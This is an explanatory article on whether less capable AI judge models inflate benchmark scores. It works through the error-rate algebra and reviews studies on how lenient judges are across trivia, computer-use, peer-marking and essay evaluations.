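# Score inflation by less capable AI judges and its effect on reported progress

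## What an AI judge's score measures and when it is too high

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks on which developers and independent testers measure AI models. A short program can mark multiple-choice answers, but essays, legal memos and proofs are harder to mark because acceptable answers can take many forms. Testers therefore often give such work to a second AI model, the *judge*, to mark. The model being tested is the *candidate*, and its published score is a tally of the judge's verdicts. The tally matches the true quality of the work only if the judge makes no mistakes or its mistakes happen to cancel out.

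In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the name "LLM-as-a-judge" to the use of large language models (LLMs) for marking answers. They argued for it because rules for marking open-ended answers are extremely hard to write, older measures that count overlapping words do not help, and human marking is slow and expensive. GPT-4, a strong model at the time, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

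Many current evaluations use a judge well below the best available, mostly to save money. GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, has 1,275 requirements spread over 100 tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has each candidate attempt every task five times and asks the judge about each requirement separately, which makes 6,375 verdicts per candidate (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The judge is GPT-5.6 Luna, which is roughly at the level of the earlier "nano" models, according to OpenAI's page *GPT-5.6 Luna*. It costs $0.20 per million input tokens (fragments of words), a tenth of the price of the mid-range version (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling tasks, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge for its balance of performance and cost, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 was among the candidates.

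Other judges are old because testers want scores to stay comparable. Artificial Analysis still uses GPT-4.1, from early 2025, to grade HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, because the original version used it. Until August 2026, the firm also used GPT-4o, from 2024, to grade new models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions.

### Three formats

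The simplest format is a verdict of right or wrong. For HLE, the judge reads the question, the candidate's answer and a *reference answer*, which the tester knows is correct, and decides whether the two answers agree.

Numeric marks suit work whose quality varies by degree, such as an essay marked from 0 to 1,000. Zheng and colleagues warned that such absolute marks would probably shift more than head-to-head comparisons when the judge changes.

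A rubric lists the requirements, or *criteria*, for a piece of work, and the judge marks each one as met or not met. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice the real problem in a piece of professional work, has 15 criteria per task. Its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, checks the candidate's output against one criterion at a time, without seeing the others, and returns pass or fail. A formula then combines the verdicts into a score. The testers instruct the judge to pass a criterion if the output addresses the substance, even imperfectly, so they partly determine how strict the judge is.

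Judges can also pick the better of two answers, which yields a win rate. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the algebra below applies to win rates too, with human preference in place of correctness.

### From two error rates to one score

Suppose each answer is in truth either right or wrong, and that a *trusted label* from an expert, a program or a formal check settles which. A judge can then err in two ways. A *wrong pass* accepts a wrong answer, or a criterion that the work does not meet. A *wrong fail* rejects a right answer. Three quantities describe how often this happens:

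- *Sensitivity*, q1, is the share of right answers that the judge passes.
- *Specificity*, q0, is the share of wrong answers that the judge fails.
- *Discrimination*, J = q0 + q1 − 1, is how much more often the judge passes right answers than wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness.

Write θ for the true score, the share of answers that are right, and p for the reported score, the share that the judge passes. The passes come from two groups. Right answers make up a share θ of the total, and the judge passes a fraction q1 of them. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge passes a fraction 1 − q0 of those. Adding the groups gives, on average,

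p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ).

A judge that passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a q1 of 0.95, a q0 of 0.70 and a J of 0.65. If a candidate answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, this judge passes 380 of the 400 right answers and 180 of the 600 wrong ones. The candidate's reported score is then 56%, while its true score is 40%.

The difference between the reported and the true score, when positive, is *inflation*. Subtracting θ from both sides of the formula gives

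p − θ = (1 − q0)(1 − θ) − (1 − q1)θ.

The first term counts wrong passes and the second counts wrong fails. A judge's score is too high only if the first term is larger, which happens when the true score is below a break-even point of (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula. For the judge in the example, the break-even point is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%.

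| True score | Reported score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% | +26.5 |
| 40% | 56% | +16 |
| 70% | 75.5% | +5.5 |
| 86% | 86% | about 0 |
| 95% | 91.75% | −3.25 |

An inaccurate judge therefore does not always inflate scores. With the two error rates swapped, the judge would pass 70% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Its discrimination would still be 0.65, but it would report 31% for the candidate that is right 40% of the time, and it would inflate only true scores below about 14%. A less accurate judge can also report a score closer to the true one. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It makes more mistakes than the judge in the running example, yet it would report 54% for the same candidate, because the right answers it rejects offset more of the wrong answers it passes.

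When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced GPT-4o and two other judges with the more capable Luna, scores also rose slightly, contrary to expectation. The increase was less than a point on its overall index for most models. The same update fixed the marking of another benchmark, so the new judge may not account for the whole rise. Still, nothing in the update suggests that the old judges' scores had been too high.

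Scores on hard benchmarks are the most prone to inflation, because most answers there are wrong and the judge may pass some of them. In the table's first row, a candidate that can do a tenth of the work appears to do more than a third of it. The amount of inflation on a hard benchmark depends almost entirely on the judge's specificity. If the judge passed only 3% of wrong answers, the same candidate's score could rise by at most 2.7 points.

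Both error rates depend on the candidate and the questions as well as the judge. Fiedler measured J for two judges on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, hardly better than chance, and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.67 for Qwen's mathematics answers and 0.18 for Gemma 3's biology answers. The formula and the correction obtained by inverting it therefore need the error rates for the specific candidate and questions.

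When a judge marks a rubric, the score also depends on how its verdicts are combined. GDP.pdf's headline score counts an attempt only if every criterion passes, and its tasks have about 13 criteria each. If the judge in the running example marks 13 criteria and its errors are independent, a flawless response passes with probability 0.95^13, about 51%. A response that misses exactly one criterion passes with probability 0.30 × 0.95^12, about 16%. A judge that inflates the average share of criteria met could therefore make an all-or-nothing score much too low. Real errors probably cluster in the same responses, which would reduce this effect.

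### The level of a score and the order of candidates

The formula can also be written as p = (1 − q0) + J·θ. If both error rates are the same for every candidate and J is positive, a higher true score always means a higher reported score on average. The reported scores are still wrong, and the gaps between candidates are smaller than the true gaps.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found this separation when AI judges marked nine candidates' answers to trivia questions against reference answers. The small model Mistral 7B agreed only moderately with human verdicts (0.66 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement), but it ranked the candidates almost exactly as humans did (a rank correlation of 0.98). In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges marked three AI systems on 65 research questions. Gemini 3 Flash, which costs about a sixth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave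 all three systems higher marks but ranked them in the same order. No independent check of the verdicts exists, so the cheaper judge's higher marks may be the accurate ones.

Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a job needs its absolute score, and that score depends on the judge. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of following many instructions at once, three judges marked the same responses from 14 models. The average pass rate was 68.1% under Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% under the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% under GPT-5.5. The 6.9-point gap between the highest and lowest averages is almost four times the difference between two successive versions of Claude Sonnet on the same test.

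### What "less capable" can mean

The claim that weak judges inflate scores requires a definition of "weak". The word often means small, and Thakur and colleagues used judges ranging from 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than 70 billion. It can also mean old, and a model may be weak by one of these measures but not the other. Luna is a small, cheap model, yet Artificial Analysis chose it as an upgrade from GPT-4o.

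A "less capable" judge can also mean one run at lower reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through before it answers. This may matter less than one would expect. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) ran ten judges at low and medium effort on answers to HLE questions and found no effect on accuracy or leniency. However, every judge had the reference answer and mostly had to compare the two, so the result may not apply to marking without a reference answer.

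Finally, a judge may be unable to solve the item that it marks. This case is closest to the intuition behind the claim, since a judge that cannot find the answer has little to check the candidate's against. On ten mathematics questions, each tried twice, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference answer. A judge that can solve the item may still mark it wrongly. On one elementary problem, GPT-4 could find the answer when asked separately, but the candidates' wrong answers still misled it. Weakness in this sense depends on both the judge and the item, so a strong model can be a weak judge of some questions, and a modest model with a reference answer may do well on questions it could never solve. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) relies on this second possibility, arguing that a judge given a full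 scoring standard only has to apply it.

### Four measures of leniency

*Leniency* is the tendency of a judge's errors to favour the candidate. Studies measure it in four ways, which can give conflicting results for the same judge.

The easiest measure of a judge's leniency is the mean mark it gives. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), in which 12 AI agents marked one another's answers, calls this "judge generosity". It can be calculated without trusted labels, but without them we can't tell whether a judge with a high mean is lenient or is right where the others are too harsh. *Agents-as-Peers* notes that its stricter judges were not necessarily more accurate.

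The signed difference between a judge's marks and human marks removes that ambiguity, to the extent that the human marks can be trusted. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges with human markers on essays from ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving examination, scored from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. All the judges' marks correlated with the human marks to a similar degree (0.47 to 0.56), so choosing a judge by correlation would not have revealed this difference. The judges' marks were also 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below for the strongest fifth. That looks like the break-even pattern on a numeric scale, though noise in the human marks could produce some of it.

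A small average gap can hide large errors. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges gave higher marks than the experts on average, and GPT-5.4 gave slightly lower ones. Grok 4.3 had the smallest average gap of the four lenient judges, at 2 percentage points, but its marks typically differed from the experts' by 13 points, more than any other judge's. Some of its marks were too high and others too low, so the errors mostly cancelled in the average.

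Vaugrante and Hagendorff instead measure the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes. Their judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but this share varied widely. Among 124 answers on which nearly all judge set-ups agreed, wrong passes made up none of GPT-5.5's errors and all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. The measure doesn't reflect how many errors a judge makes, so a judge with two mistakes in 600 can score 100%. The labels came partly from the judges' own majority vote, which would hide any mistake that most of them shared.

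Thakur and colleagues model a judge as reaching the correct verdict with some probability and otherwise guessing. They estimate P+, the probability that a guessing judge marks an answer correct. In terms of the formula above, the probability of reaching the correct verdict equals J, and P+ equals (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1), which is the break-even point. GPT-4 Turbo, with an estimated P+ of 0.69, would therefore inflate the score of any candidate whose true score was below 69%, and Llama 2 70B, at 0.99, would inflate nearly every candidate's score. JudgeLM 7B, a small model, had an estimated P+ of 0.19 and would deflate most scores.

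The judge of the running example looks quite different under the four measures, depending on whose work it marks:

| Measure | Candidate right 40% of the time | Candidate right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean mark given | 56% | 88.5% |
| Signed gap from trusted labels | +16 points | −1.5 points |
| Share of errors that are wrong passes | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of passing when unsure (P+) | 86% | 86% |

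Only P+ stays the same when the quality of the candidates changes, provided the two error rates also stay the same. Using the signed gap or the share of errors, one study could find this judge lenient and another could find it strict simply because their candidates differed in quality.

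## Whether weaker judges are more lenient

The oldest detailed evidence that weaker judges are more lenient comes from a 2024 trivia experiment by Thakur and colleagues. Nine models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with short factual answers. Eleven AI judges then marked each answer as correct or incorrect against a list of accepted answers. On a sample of the answers, individual human markers agreed with the human majority 98.5% of the time, so there was little doubt about which answers were right. Most of the judges passed about the same number of right answers, but the weaker ones caught far fewer of the wrong answers.

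Every model in that experiment is now obsolete, but the experiment is still useful because it separates two reasons a judge might be lenient.

### How often a judge guesses, and in which direction

In the two-part model above, a judge reaches the correct verdict with probability Pc, which equals J, and otherwise guesses "correct" with probability P+. A wrong answer passes only when the judge guesses "correct", which happens with probability (1 − Pc)·P+. So a judge may pass many wrong answers because it guesses often, because its guesses lean towards "correct", or both.

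The table shows this calculation for all eleven judges, ordered from closest to loosest agreement with humans. The last column compares each judge's average score for the nine candidates with the human average of 69.75%.

| Judge | Pc | P+ | Wrong answers passed, (1 − Pc)·P+ | Judge's average minus human average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.12 | +2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.10 | +1.4 |
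| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.09 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.19 | +2.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.23 | +4.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.34 | +9.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.26 | +10.1 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.06 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.27 | +13.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.28 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.54 | +2.1 |

The three best judges passed about a tenth of the wrong answers, and most of the others passed between a fifth and a half. The difference comes mainly from how often they guessed. P+, the probability that a judge passes an answer when it guesses, shows no clear trend. It is 0.90 for Llama 3 70B, one of the best judges, and 0.87 for Gemma 2B, the worst. If Mistral 7B had guessed as rarely as GPT-4 Turbo but kept its own P+, it would have passed 11% of wrong answers instead of 26%. GPT-4 Turbo passed 9%,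 so its lower P+ accounts for only two points of the gap. Thakur and colleagues conclude that models tend to judge positively when in doubt and that small models do so more, but their estimates support the first claim better than the second.

JudgeLM 7B, a model trained specifically for judging, is the exception in the table. Its published P+ of 0.19 suggests a strict judge, and the two-part model implies that it would give the candidates about 54% on average. It gave them 75% and marked eight of the nine above their human scores. The published P+ may be inverted, since a value of 0.81 (one minus 0.19) would imply an average of 73%. I would not count JudgeLM as evidence that small judges can be strict.

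The estimates for some of the other weak judges also look too low. Humans marked 30.25% of all answers wrong, and Llama 2 7B's scores were on average 15.2 points too high. Even if it passed every right answer, it must have passed at least half of the wrong ones, but the estimate was 28%. The same reasoning gives at least 44% for Llama 3 8B and at least 33% for Mistral 7B. On these figures, the gap between weak and strong judges was wider than the two-part model suggests.

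The finding that weaker judges are more lenient is partly circular, because the experiment ranks judges by their agreement with humans, and a judge that passes more wrong answers agrees with humans less by definition. But the ranking does show that the weaker judges' extra errors were mostly wrong passes, when they could have been wrong fails. Gemma 2B is an exception. It gave one version of Llama 2 13B 87% where humans gave 73%, and the other version 41% where humans gave 56.5%. Its average is close to the human one because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

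A judge's size, a measure of capability that does not depend on its verdicts, only loosely predicts its leniency. Among the Llama 2 judges, the 7B model gave scores that were on average 15 points too high, compared with 5 for the 13B model and 10 for the 70B. Llama 3 8B gave scores 13 points too high, while its successor of the same size, Llama 3.1 8B, was less than 3 points too high.

Thakur and colleagues also tested the judges on dummy candidates, one of which answered "Yes" to every question and another "Sure". Some judges, notably Llama 2 70B, marked many of these answers correct, although the prompt included the accepted answers. These judges did better when the dummy candidate repeated the question. The suggested explanation is that a judge given an irrelevant answer may evaluate one of the accepted answers instead, which is correct. Some judges also marked answers wrong that were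 copied word for word from the accepted list, so part of the problem was probably that they did not keep to the task.

### Recent judges without a reference answer

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence for the claim in *OSReward*. They tested 27 judges on the work of AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. The test set has 1,019 recorded attempts at tasks on the web, Android, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people independently labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each judge saw the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions, and had to decide without a reference answer whether the agent had completed the task.

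The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 11% of the failed attempts, while the least accurate, Qwen3-VL-30B, passed 54%. Both passed nearly all the successful attempts (91% and 99.8%). The agents succeeded in 43% of the attempts in this set, so the measured success rate would be about 46% with Opus as the judge and about 74% with Qwen. On a harder subset of 284 attempts, chosen partly because the human labellers disagreed about them, Opus passed 30% of the failures, GPT-4o 83% and Qwen more than 98%.

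Here the weak judges differed from the strong ones in the direction of their guesses as well as in how often they guessed. If we apply the two-part model to these error rates, P+ is about 0.56 for Opus, 0.91 for GPT-4o and almost 1 for Qwen. But every judge's most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task, and even the strongest gave about two wrong passes for every wrong fail.

As in the trivia experiment, accuracy on the very items being marked is a poor measure of capability for this purpose. Comparing larger and smaller models from the same developer avoids the problem:

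| Judge | Failed attempts passed | Successful attempts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.3% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5 | 12.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 45.1% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% |

The smaller model was more lenient in the GPT-5 and Qwen pairs. In the GPT-5.4 pair, both models passed the same share of failures, but the smaller one wrongly rejected more successes. Among the Claude models, the mid-sized one was the most lenient, while Haiku, the smallest, rejected about as many failures as Opus but also far more successes. All the small models in the table were less accurate than the larger models in their families, but only some were more lenient.

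*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* is consistent with the claim that weaker judges are more lenient, but adds little evidence for it. GPT-5.4 was the only one of the five judges that was not lenient, and it was also the most reliable. Five judges are too few to tell whether this was due to its reliability or to something else specific to that model.

### Models that take the test and then mark it

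A cleaner design measures each model's ability by having it do the work before marking it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) did this with eight models and a Thai bar examination. Two of the human examiners gave fairly high marks to essays that reached the correct conclusion with incomplete reasoning, while a third withheld marks for the missing reasoning. Models that had done worse in the examination tended to agree with the two more generous examiners, but the correlation was only −0.34. Without one outlier, Qwen 3.5 Plus, it was −0.90. The study describes the result as exploratory, and a correlation that depends this much on one model out of eight is weak evidence. The proposed mechanism is still plausible, because a model that can recognise a correct conclusion but can't construct the argument for it may have little besides the conclusion to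 judge by.

*Agents-as-Peers* used the same idea with 12 models. Each model wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and marked every model's answers from 1 to 10, without seeing which model had written each one. This produced 55,440 marks, excluding those that models gave themselves. A model's peer score is the average mark it received from the other 11, and its generosity is the average mark it gave them. The correlation between peer score and generosity was −0.685, so models that did better tended to mark more harshly.

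Because it includes only 12 models, the study does not conclude from this that stronger models are harsher judges. A standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.90 to −0.18, which excludes zero but leaves the strength of the relationship very uncertain.

The two averages would also be correlated even if weaker judges were no more lenient, because a model's generosity leaves out its own answers. The best model therefore marks a slightly worse set of answers than the other models do, and the worst model marks a slightly better set. If all 12 judges were identical, generosity would still fall by one-eleventh of a point for every point of peer score, and the correlation would be exactly −1. This effect is small in points, and the judges differed markedly in generosity, so it probably explains only part of the result. But the correlation on its own overstates the evidence that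 weaker judges are more lenient.

Peer score seems to be a reasonable measure of ability, at least where the study could check it. When the same models answered 264 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, their peer scores correlated with their true accuracy at 0.904. The marks they gave themselves correlated with it at only 0.538. Part of that difference may come from averaging, since a peer score pools 11 judges and a self-mark comes from one. The check was weaker on the questions the models had written themselves, where peer marks for individual answers correlated at 0.520 with those of a single human marker.

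Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, reached the opposite conclusion with five models that marked one another on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-part conversation questions, marked out of 10, and MindEval has 50 simulated therapy sessions, marked out of 5. They report that strictness did not track capability and that it changed between benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and among the harshest on MindEval.

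The table shows averages of their published marks. "Score received" is the average that all five judges gave the model's work, and "mark given" is the average that the model gave all five candidates.

| Model | MT-Bench: score received | MT-Bench: mark given | MindEval: score received | MindEval: mark given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 8.99 | 3.85 | 3.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 7.55 | 3.93 | 3.38 |
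| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 7.79 | 4.43 | 3.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.79 | 3.40 | 4.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.13 | 7.96 | 2.48 | 3.75 |

On MindEval, the two weakest models were the two most lenient judges. On MT-Bench, they were also more lenient than GPT-5.2 and Claude, but Gemini broke the pattern. These results are therefore weaker evidence against the claim than the summary suggests, although with five models one exception is enough to break any trend. There is also no independent measure of the correct scores, so a judge counts as lenient only relative to the other four, and the whole panel could be too generous or too harsh.

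Qwen 2.5 7B looks moderate on average because it overrated weak work and underrated strong work, which I think matters more than the average itself. On MT-Bench, it gave all five candidates nearly the same mark, between 7.87 and 8.02, while Claude's marks for them ran from 5.99 to 8.68. Qwen gave 7.87 to Llama 3.3 70B, the second-weakest candidate, where GPT-5.2 gave 6.90 and Claude gave 7.26. It gave Gemini 8.02, lower than any other judge's mark. A tester using Qwen would therefore get an inflated score for a weak candidate, but might not for a strong one.

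### Essays

The best-designed study with contrary evidence is *LLM Judges as Raters*, from August 2026, which fixed its hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. Twelve judges each marked 977 Portuguese essays at least three times. Eleven were harsher than the human markers, and the most lenient and the harshest judge were 219 points apart on the 1,000-point scale. On 1,400 English school essays, all eleven judges still available were harsher than the human markers. The spread between judges on those essays was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay task, while the two trained humans who marked each essay differed on average by 1% or less.

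The cheaper models, taken here as the weaker judges, were more lenient than the expensive ones on the Portuguese essays but slightly harsher on the English ones. On the Portuguese essays, the six cheap judges averaged 62 points below the human marks, the four mid-priced ones 102 below and the two premium ones 137 below. On the English essays, the cheap judges averaged 20% of the scale below the human marks and the premium ones 17.5% below. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheap models, was the harshest judge on the English essays.

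Newer versions were not consistently stricter either. Marks fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 and by 19 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. They rose by 45 from Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. A tester could not predict from these figures whether a new judge would be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaced.

All twelve judges ranked the Portuguese essays about equally well, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are much worse than others at telling good work from bad, and it does not refute the trivia and computer-use results. It does show that judges with a similar ability to tell good essays from bad can differ widely in how high they mark. The meaning of an essay mark of 600 also depends entirely on the convention of the people who award it. A judge that gives the same essay 450 may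 identify the same faults but use the scale differently, whereas a judge that passes a wrong trivia answer has made a mistake.

The judges tended to overrate weak Portuguese essays and underrate strong ones, much as Qwen 2.5 7B did on MT-Bench. Noise in the human marks could account for some of this pattern. The English essays have two human marks each, so we can check by sorting the essays by the first mark and comparing the judges' scores with the second. When checked this way, the pattern held for two of the four English essay tasks, disappeared for one and reversed for the other. The pattern is therefore real for some tasks, but the size measured on the Portuguese essays is an upper bound on its true size there.

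### What else changes a judge's leniency

A judge's leniency can depend as much on its instructions as on the model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten judges HLE questions with reference answers and tried three levels of detail in the prompt. With the shortest prompt, the judges made about 330 wrong passes and 75 wrong fails out of 12,000 verdicts, so 81% of their errors were wrong passes. With the longest, they made about 250 wrong passes and 225 wrong fails, and the share fell to 52%. The detailed prompt therefore made the judges stricter but not more accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, rewording the marking guide barely changed the order of the judges from lenient to harsh in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. Comparing judges under a single prompt may therefore partly measure how each one responds to that prompt.

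Model family is another confound. The least lenient of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's ten judges was GPT-OSS 120B, a model from 2025, which was also the most accurate. It wrongly passed an answer in about 30 of its 3,600 verdicts. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer model, did so in about 210. The answers came from another Gemini model, so the shared family may have contributed. With a reference answer, all ten judges were at least 94% accurate, and general ability appears to have had little to do with whether their few errors were lenient or strict.

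Some flaws in judges are more predictable than leniency. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested how often eight judges changed their verdict on a pair of answers when the two answers swapped places. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, reversed 32% of its verdicts, while the much stronger MiniMax models reversed 12% to 15%. The correlation between accuracy and the reversal rate was −0.957. A judge that reverses its verdict must be wrong in at least one of the two orders, so higher accuracy limits how many reversals a judge can make. Leniency has no such link to accuracy, because a judge can make many mistakes and still be too strict.

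### How far the claim holds

A judge with a low J must pass more wrong answers than one with a high J, fail more right answers, or both. Which errors increase depends on the model's tendencies, the prompt and the task, and can't be worked out from J alone. The studies disagree largely because they vary all three at once.

Much weaker judges have mostly erred in the candidate's favour. Small open models passed a third to a half of wrong trivia answers, while the best judges of the time passed about a tenth. Among judges of computer tasks, the weakest passed five times as large a share of failures as the best. I expect such judges to inflate scores whenever they mark work that is either right or wrong, particularly if most of it is wrong and there is no reference answer.

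The claim is much less reliable when testers choose between a leading model and a cheaper one from the same developer, which is the choice they usually face. GPT-5-mini was more lenient than GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini was not more lenient than GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was stricter than Claude Sonnet 4.6. For essays and other work marked on a scale, price and release date did not consistently predict leniency. A benchmark's use of a cheap judge is a reason to check what share of wrong answers that judge passes on similar work, but it is not enough to conclude that the scores are too high.

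## Which wrong answers a weak judge passes, and why

The common explanation for lenient judging is that failing an answer takes more work than passing it. A judge has to find a specific fault to fail an answer, such as a false statement, a missing step or an ignored requirement, but it can pass an answer simply because it found nothing wrong. On this account, gaps in a judge's knowledge mainly lead it to pass wrong answers whose faults it misses. It still marks right answers correctly, because they have no faults to find.

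Suppose, under this account, that a judge notices the real fault in a wrong answer with probability d, and invents a fault with probability f whether the answer is right or wrong. It passes a right answer unless it invents a fault, so the probability of passing one is q1 = 1 − f. It passes a wrong answer only if it misses the real fault and invents none, so that probability is 1 − q0 = (1 − d)(1 − f). With f at 5%, a judge passes 95% of right answers whatever the value of d. It passes about 10% of wrong answers if it notices 90% of real faults, and about 48% if it notices 50%.

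A weak judge is therefore lenient only if its weakness is missing faults rather than inventing them. Applied to the computer-use results above, the formula implies that Qwen3-VL-30B noticed the fault in only 46% of failed attempts and invented almost none. Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed 84%, nearly as many as Claude Opus 4.6 (87%), but it invented far more faults, which makes it strict.

There is good experimental evidence that a judge marks less accurately when it lacks the relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that it then tends to pass the answer. Some weak judges miss more faults than they invent, while others do not.

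### Questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests how a judge's own knowledge affects its grading. The researchers had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Each response received three verdicts from human experts, who marked it wrong if it contained any mistake. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. Because the experts had also marked those models' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from the ones it had got wrong.

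The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts when it marked single responses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | No reference, judge could answer | No reference, judge could not | Expert reference, judge could answer | Expert reference, judge could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
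| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges did much worse on questions they could not answer themselves than on those they could, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. Yi did poorly on both kinds. Most of GPT-4o's trouble came from not knowing the answer, since an expert's reference answer raised it from 0.16 to 0.81 on the questions it could not answer. The questions a judge gets wrong are also harder, so their answers might be harder for anyone to mark.

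A small judge with a good reference answer also did better than a large judge with a poor one. Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references scored 0.54 and 0.56 on its two groups of questions. GPT-4o, using its own answers as references, scored 0.52 on the questions it could answer and 0.13 on the rest. The groups do not match exactly because the two models could answer different questions, but the gap on the second group is far too large for that to explain.

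*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gave the judge the missing knowledge directly. In one experiment, the judge's discrimination J was 0.29 with no help, 0.70 with the knowledge that the item called for and 0.84 with the reference answer. (J is calculated here from the paper's balanced accuracies, which are averages of q0 and q1.) With the reference answer, the judge wrongly rejected 4.4% of right answers, which together with its J implies that it still passed about 12% of wrong ones. The 4.4% is partly an artefact, because a right answer repeats the reference and leaves the judge little to object to.

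A judge may also hold a false belief, which is worse than having none, because a judge that shares the candidate's misconception will find no error in the answer. No experiment here measures how often that happens, but judges' own beliefs clearly affect their verdicts. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones and found that marks became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge believed. Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges overrule deliberately incorrect references.

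### Passing when in doubt

Missing knowledge can make a judge pass wrong answers as well as fail correct ones. In the finance experiment, expert references reduced both kinds of error.

Krumdick and colleagues edited the experts' reference answers to reach a wrong result while keeping their style. Judges given these references passed few wrong answers and failed many right ones. A reference taken at random from another question did not have this effect. Judges seem to fail an answer once they have a specific objection to it, whether or not the objection is valid. Faulty references also occur in practice. Of the 40 GPT-4-written references supplied with the MT-Bench questions, 15 contained a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges relying only on references also gave low scores to correct answers that the references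 left out.

Without a reference answer, judges tend to err in the other direction. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages, first assessing how much each knew about the task, then varying whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. As the title indicates, judges without one can be too generous, giving wrong answers too much credit. Numeric ratings also tend to run high. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts, and the ratings bunched near the top of the scale. The proposed reason is that most responses look strong when judged one at a time. That fits the fault-finding account, though a set of mostly good responses would also receive high ratings.

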